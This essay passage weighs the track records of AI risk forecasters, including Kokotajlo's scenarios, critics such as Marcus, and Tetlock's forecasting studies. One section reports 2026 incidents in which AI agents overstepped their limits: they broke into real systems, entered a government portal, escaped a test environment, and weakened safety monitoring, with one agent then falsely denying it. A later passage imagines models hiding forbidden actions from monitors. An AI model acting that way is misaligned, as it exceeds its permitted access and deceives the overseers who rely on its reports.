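Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that people who make decisions need the numbers as well as the ideas. For example, a donor might want to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone anyway, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing the pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, it does so in one case in two, which makes the donor's money worth 5,000 times as much.

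Ngo is persuasive about which ideas deserve study, and Shah is persuasive about how much to believe them. Yudkowsky's record is a fair reason to discount his near-certainty, but it has little bearing on Hubinger's estimate, which is much less confident and comes from someone else. Yudkowsky now generally refuses to say when superintelligence will arrive, so later events will add little to his record.

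### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He described the most plausible next year, then the most plausible year to follow that one, and so on. He expected to get many details wrong.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions for the first three years. Its author spent only about an hour scoring them and relied largely on intuition.

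| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

If we leave out the ambiguous predictions, as Karnofsky did for the science fiction writers, Kokotajlo was right 73 percent of the time and Asimov 44 percent. The comparison favors Kokotajlo, because he was predicting at most three years ahead and Asimov about 36. Kokotajlo's accuracy also fell with distance, from seven out of nine predictions for the first year to seven out of 16 for the third.

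Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions for the later years in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would stop competing mainly on the size of their models and would let models work for longer before answering, with several copies checking one another's work. He had also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and people to argue about what the results meant. Both happened in 2025.

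Chip factories took longer to build than he expected, so the chip shortage did not ease in 2024. He predicted that AI propaganda would divide the internet until liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he adds that outsiders can't easily measure such propaganda. He expected chatbots to have hundreds of millions of users by 2026, but AI now has more than a billion.

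Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay could almost pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but the outside scoring supports him on technology. In that scoring, Kokotajlo did better on technical details than on society, like the science fiction writers before him.

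### How AI 2027 is doing

Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so he already thought there was about an even chance that events would move more slowly.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. At that rate, something they had expected to take 20 months would take about 31.

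AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted.

By August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, though it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because they had dropped some older predictions, including those about tests in mid-2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, also judges that the scenario was wrong about China, whose government had not merged its AI projects by the middle of 2026.

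The authors assigned these grades themselves. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track about a year after they were published. Of those 27, 14 were confirmed. Of the other 26, four were behind schedule, and the rest were only beginning to show or could not be tested yet.

Kokotajlo has also changed his forecast for the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. His median date moved later during 2025, then earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It moved slightly earlier again in August.

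Paul Ehrlich and Ray Kurzweil also changed their dates, but only to postpone them when the predicted events failed to happen. Kokotajlo has moved his in both directions and published his reasons each time, as a forecaster should when new evidence comes in. Since August, however, he and his colleagues have been forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, which makes his forecasts harder to score. If governments slow AI development and the automated coder is late, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong.

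Other capability forecasts can soon be checked. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic is probably the only AI company with an official date for AGI. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, but the forecast also covers subjects such as biology and engineering, and early 2027 is only a few months away.

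Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI would match people at most intellectual work by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind.

None of these scores covers a catastrophe. When Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 scenario should raise her belief in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario covers less time but more technological change.

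### What critics said AI would not do

Gary Marcus made some forecasts in 2022 definite enough to score. He offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would still be unable to do certain things in 2029, such as turning any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. His forecast about proofs is close to failing. In October 2026 OpenAI posted more than 700 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, and about 45 percent came with code for checking the proofs, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

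Another of his tasks was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and his forecast for that task still looks good. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Marcus's well-known 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" gave no date, but progress over the next four years makes its title look wrong. He can reply that today's best systems rely on tools such as proof checkers, and that he had long argued for combining neural networks with other methods.

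In September 2026, Marcus forecast that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He will probably be right, but a single outcome will be little evidence that he understands AI better than his opponents. He shares one of their premises, that superintelligent machines will presumably exist at some point.

A prediction by Yann LeCun failed sooner. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that even a very large model trained only on text would never learn facts such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

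Ioan Marc Jones wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI can't yet do this without people, but Jones's claim goes too far. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, twice the share in March. Jones also wrote that the predicted job losses had not happened, but economists still dispute that.

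Ball has made few testable forecasts. In September 2026 he complained that predictions of doom or utopia get more attention than accounts of AI as "merely a useful tool and also a slop factory". Two months later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, so "merely" now looks wrong. He also doubts a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. It is too early to tell whether he is right, but drug developers share his doubt.

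Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" on AI. He admitted that some optimists about progress had been wrong too, including Amodei, who had expected human-level AI by now. Kokotajlo was choosing examples from memory, as critics do when they list failed prophecies. The moderates were also right about something important, because most of the quantities forecast in *AI 2027* reached their predicted levels late. Nobody seems to have scored the predictions of a critic of AI warnings as thoroughly as others have scored Kokotajlo's, partly because few critics have published year-by-year forecasts.

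### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2026 AI companies reported misbehavior outside staged demonstrations. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

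OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October. One agent had entered an Australian government health portal. In two cases that OpenAI described later that month, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

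Ball gives a more skeptical account of an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thinks the model was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

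Mitchell is right that careless engineers made the incident possible. But people who warn about AI expect such carelessness, and they worry about what capable systems will do when it happens. An off switch gives little protection if nobody is watching the system, and an agent that weakens monitoring makes it less likely that someone will be watching.

The incidents support the warning that AI agents will sometimes pursue a task past the limits their makers intended, and occasionally give a false account of what they did. They also show that agents can carry out attacks with little human help, which Lifland and Kokotajlo were still unsure about in February. In some respects the forecasters expected less trouble than there was. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 nothing in ordinary use would be as extreme as the worst incidents of 2023 and 2024. The forecasters now name a possible exception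 from that July, when Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

No incident has tested the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or that people could not stop one. The agents in these cases were trying to finish tasks people had given them. People found out and stopped them, and the damage was small.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's risk assessment in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would reveal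 a higher risk if there were one.

This matters for Roose's remark about systems that keep not ending the world. If present models are safe mainly because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, both Hubinger and his critics would have expected no catastrophe from them, so the lack of one is hardly evidence for either side. It would be strong evidence against someone who had said that GPT-4 or its immediate successors would probably kill everyone, but prominent warners did not say that. METR's judgment also gives people who trust the safety record so far a reason for concern, because limited capability is the safeguard that companies are working hardest to remove.

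### Does doom sell?

Critics also doubt the motives of people who warn about AI. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilization presumably supports that belief. Hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since the pause letter.

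Marcus thinks the warnings have mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Jones uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates how powerful a technology is. He also suspects some companies ask for regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who says talk of extinction can distract from harms happening now.

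Warnings may well attract investors, but it is hard to tell how much because investors had other reasons to put money into AI over the same years, including fast-growing revenue and much better models. A company selling AI also has an obvious reason to call it safe, and warnings of extinction help those who want to regulate AI or stop its development through the courts, as some nonprofits tried to do in November 2026.

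The explanation that people warn about AI to raise the value of AI companies fits executives better than people who have left those companies. Hinton and Coxon resigned before giving their warnings. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his wealth rather than sign a promise not to criticize the company. In September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the AI Futures Project posted proposals that summer for slowing American AI development. Someone trying to raise the value of AI companies would be unlikely to do these things. Some people who warn do gain attention, book sales or donations, and their critics can too.

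If executives warn of catastrophe because it helps sales, their warnings are weak evidence, but that does not weaken the evidence from people who gain nothing by speaking. A forecaster's motives also don't change how accurate a prediction was. This applies to Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, whatever his reasons for writing them, and to Yudkowsky's forecast for 2010, which was wrong even though he was sincere.

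Outsiders would not have to guess at motives if they could examine the evidence. Jones complains that companies keep their data secret and can't explain how their systems work. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic were using danger to advertise its models, it would have had good reason to publish those examples.

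## When a forecaster's record stops being informative

People who warn about AI have a fair record on the pace of the technology but almost no record on catastrophe. Listeners who judge a warning of extinction by the speaker's forecasts about chatbots assume that skill at predicting the technology carries over to predicting catastrophe.

### Four conditions

A forecaster's record is a good guide to a new forecast if it contains enough resolved forecasts to separate skill from luck, those forecasts answered the same kind of question as the new one, the causes behind the earlier outcomes still operate, and people would have noticed if the forecaster had been wrong. Forecasts of tomorrow's rain meet all four conditions, since a result comes in every day and anyone can see whether it rained.

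People who forecast rare events seldom make enough forecasts to be judged by their records. A dam with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has an 82 percent chance of standing for 20 years. An inspector who calls it perfectly safe every year will therefore probably have a clean record after 20 years, even though he is wrong.

A good record on one kind of question can also mislead people about another. Isaac Asimov had been right about machines, but readers who trusted him about society for that reason would have made a mistake, since his long-range predictions about technology's effects were usually wrong.

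A forecaster's record can still look excellent after the conditions that produced it have changed. American house prices had rarely fallen nationwide since the 1930s, so lenders who expected them to hold up had been right for decades. By 2006 many borrowers could repay only if prices kept rising. The lenders' record came from a market with far fewer such loans and was a poor guide to what happened next.

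People don't always learn of their mistakes. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may not hear that the patient died a week later in another city. Extinction is the extreme case. Because of observation selection, a forecaster who puts its probability at zero will have a perfect score for as long as anyone is alive to check.

### What Tetlock's experts got right and wrong

The best-known study of expert forecasts began in the mid-1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started asking specialists for predictions about world politics and scoring their accuracy. He followed 284 of them for about 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios, the specialists came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and made more than 82,000 predictions. Long Now (2007) gives the total as 28,000, probably because each question had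 three possible answers.

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. An expert divided ten points among three outcomes according to how likely each seemed. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75 percent, by more than 3.25 percent, or by something in between. Tetlock then checked whether outcomes that experts had rated at 10 percent happened about 10 percent of the time, and did the same for higher ratings. He also checked how well the experts distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

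The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal probability. They did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that the recent past would continue, and were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though people who cite the study against experts rarely mention this. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock calls overconfidence the main finding. Events that experts were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time.

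Long Now also reports that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. That counts against Bailey's claim that people are especially bad at apocalyptic foresight, although Tetlock mostly asked about elections and growth rates rather than catastrophes.

How the experts thought did matter. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs," who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from "foxes," who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes were more accurate. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them, by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. A hedgehog can believe in free markets, socialism, coming apocalypse or endless progress, so this finding doesn't favor either side of the argument over AI. It does suggest watching how forecasters on both sides respond to events they did not expect.

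The hedgehogs had excuses for their scores. Some said they had nearly been right, though they rarely made the same allowance for opponents. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores for these excuses, and the foxes still scored better. Hedgehogs also said that the questions covered too short a period and that the long-run trend was clear. But they believed in contradictory long-run trends, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run too.

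### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most of those questions had an answer within five years. Tetlock had also put a few longer-range questions to much smaller groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

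Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock counted people as experts if the subject was central to their careers, and compared them with well-educated generalists. The table combines the results for all three time spans. Lower Brier scores are better.

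| | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons: false alarms among forecasts above 50% | 23% | 45% |
| Changes of borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Changes of borders: false alarms among forecasts above 50% | 24% | 27% |

Nuclear specialists raised about half as many false alarms as generalists and missed fewer real cases. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists.

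Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the difference lies in the subjects. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a program to produce it, and specialists know what to look for. Political scientists have no comparably firm account of when a province will break away. Forecasts about AI probably divide similarly. Specialists can measure trends in computing power and investment, but nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would treat people.

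The study's sample is tiny. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and the scale made them choose between zero and 10 percent for unlikely events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. The study provides good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but very little evidence about how common this is.

The 1997 group also forecast the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons put it at 11 percent on average, and the others at 18 percent. No attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come by 2007, they would have scored worse, and the paper warns that a single "ill-timed nuclear war" could ruin the standing of the best forecasters. Nobody can tell from the outcome what the risk was. Even if it was 5 percent a year, there was a 28 percent chance of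 25 years without an attack.

For the next 50 and 100 years, the specialists and the others gave almost the same estimates, about 30 and 40 percent. A reader would therefore learn little by following the more accurate group.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In 2011 American intelligence agencies began sponsoring much larger forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team took part and identified *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in them. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock works, later ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, to compare superforecasters' views on the gravest dangers with those of specialists. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results. The 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and earned rewards for persuading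 one another as well as for accuracy.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. All of these figures are far below Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, but the participants last revised their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

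By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters and the experts had been almost equally accurate on these, although the superforecasters had earned their title by being right in the past. Both groups did much better than members of the public. Neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

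The largest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

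On each question, the experts had given the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so a fairer ratio is closer to the one for a single question. But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. They expected machines to remove 60 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 32 times.

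The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With 38 questions over about three years, luck may explain much of the difference in accuracy between participants and could hide a real connection. For now, though, nobody can defend 3 percent or 0.38 percent on the grounds that the more accurate forecasters chose it.

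The errors about AI matter in a different way, because their effect depends on why a forecaster chose a number. A superforecaster who gave 0.38 percent because they expected AI to improve slowly has lost part of the reason for that number and should raise it. The errors don't weaken the case for that number if it was based on the expectation that people would keep control of even very capable systems.

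The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from that spring of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the likely date, and superforecasters gave 2047. If half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, the typical expert puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent.

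The superforecasters had been more skeptical than the experts about AI's effect on society, but within nine months they had moved nearly all the way to the experts' view. Both groups may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, succeeding 80 percent of the time. Experts expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

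### Being right once

After a disaster, journalists look for the person who predicted it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that this person is often a poor forecaster. According to the abstract, their evidence comes from a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

Denrell and Fang used three years of the survey's forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School. They counted how often each economist had correctly predicted an unusually high or low figure. The economist with the most such successes, six, had the worst record overall. That economist's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the rest, Denrell (2013) told the *Harvard Business Review* in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.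 Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after meeting a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

Careful forecasters seldom predict extremes, because extremes are rare. People who overreact to a single sign predict them often, and some of those predictions come true. Suppose 90 of 100 economists are careful, and each foresees one in ten of the crashes that happen. The other ten predict a crash every year. When a crash comes, about 19 economists will have predicted it, including the ten who predict one every year.

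*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can be badly misleading. In a simulation of a quantity that usually stays near zero, a forecaster who used all the available information had an average error of 0.64, and one who added 2.5 to every forecast had an average error of 2.51. But among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the second forecaster's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. Forecasters who know that people will judge them only after a catastrophe have a reason to keep predicting one. Italian courts gave seismologists such a reason in 2012, when they convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of an earthquake that had killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The country's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

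Scoring forecasters only on years without a catastrophe is a mistake, because it rewards people who always say that nothing will happen. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the forecaster who gives extinction the lowest probability always scores best.

So a single correct warning adds little to a forecaster's credibility until someone has checked all their other warnings. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan predicted a banking crisis, but that alone is a weak reason to believe him about the next one. His account of how bankers' pay encouraged hidden risks was a better reason, and people could have checked it at the time. Denrell and Fang's result has limits. They studied numbers that move erratically from quarter to quarter, and Denrell contrasts such fields with sprinting, where nobody wins an Olympic final by luck. Their result also doesn't count against someone like Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario was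 right on many ordinary points rather than one spectacular one.

### Three records against the four conditions

The table applies the conditions to the records at issue in the argument from false alarms.

| | Declinists on American power | Declinists as evidence about AI | AI forecasters on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough resolved forecasts | Many, but in a few connected waves | Many, in the same few waves | Almost none about catastrophe |
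| Same kind of question | Yes | No | Rarely, as most concern what AI can do |
| Causes still operate | Some do | Only the human habit of alarm | Doubtful |
| Failures can be observed | Yes | Yes | False alarms can, a missed extinction can't |

The declinists' record justifies distrust of any predicted date for American decline that assumes a rival's boom will continue, and of pessimism about American power that follows a lost war or a recession. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, and many declinists made at least the first mistake. But their record can't show that American primacy will last, because China's population gives it an advantage that earlier rivals lacked.

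The declinists' record is almost worthless as evidence about the dangers of AI. Suppose Samuelson had been right and the Soviet economy had overtaken America's in 1984. Declinism would have had a great success, but nobody would have had a reason to think superintelligence more dangerous. If a success would not have raised our estimate of the danger, the failures can't lower it by much. The record can help us judge AI warnings only by showing how alarmed people behave. For instance, the declinists repeated one another and adopted a new reason when the old one failed, and it makes sense to watch for both habits among people who warn about AI.

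AI forecasters' past predictions help in judging when very capable systems will arrive, and on that question the record favors people who expected fast progress over those who expected little. The record can't show whether such systems would kill everyone. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that protection will disappear if the companies succeed in building very capable systems. The critics' record is also limited, since correctly saying for years that the latest model would not end the world does not make someone an authority on a model that can do everything people can.

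### Holding long-range forecasters to account

Even though a forecaster's record is such weak evidence about extinction, people who predict it aren't free to claim anything. Tetlock's hedgehogs wanted that freedom when they said that only the long run counted. But a forecaster whose main claim can't be scored for decades can also make claims that can be scored sooner.

Intermediate predictions are the simplest thing to check when a forecaster's record is uninformative. Someone who expects AI to take control from people by 2035 must expect a good deal to happen before 2030, and can say what. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by staff, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated. They want governments to agree in advance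 on which events would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI system finishing several-week software projects by itself, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

Such predictions need exact definitions. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines. A forecaster who predicts only "human-level AI" can decide afterward which of the two they meant.

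A vivid, detailed sequence of steps can make an outcome feel more probable than it is. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and then had them estimate the probabilities of many separate scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but according to Collins they added up to 1.58 on average. The foxes did worst, at 2.09. Anyone who writes or reads a month-by-month story about AI should estimate the probability of the final outcome before going through the steps.

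Forecasters should also state the conditions their forecasts depend on. A 20 percent chance of disaster is of little use to a government unless it knows how far a given policy would change the figure. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would advance under several hypothetical conditions. A forecast about what happens "if nobody regulates AI" no longer applies once somebody does, but forecasters can also say what they expect if governments do regulate, so that one of the two forecasts always applies.

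We can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other before we know the outcomes. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study put the chance of nuclear war at 11 percent over 25 years and 40 percent over 100. If the risk stays constant, 11 percent over 25 years implies 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37 percent, over 100. The generalists said 18 percent over 25 years, which implies 55 percent over 100, but they said 42. These are group averages, so some individuals may have been more consistent. Still, the specialists were also more consistent on the other questions, and more accurate about which countries would get the bomb.

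The most useful predictions test the mechanism that a warning depends on. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opponents design a test together and commit beforehand to how much each result would change their minds. Suppose Hubinger's side holds that more capable AI systems will increasingly hide forbidden actions from their monitors, even after training meant to prevent it. Both sides might agree that this trend has an 80 percent chance of appearing by 2030 if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If it appears, someone who thought the danger was 10 percent likely to be real should move to 31 percent, and a skeptic who started at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent. If it doesn't, they should fall to 2.7 and 0.25 percent, respectively.

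In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and others brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. Neither group changed its estimate of the long-term risk much after hearing the other's arguments, but the two groups agreed on questions that should be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.
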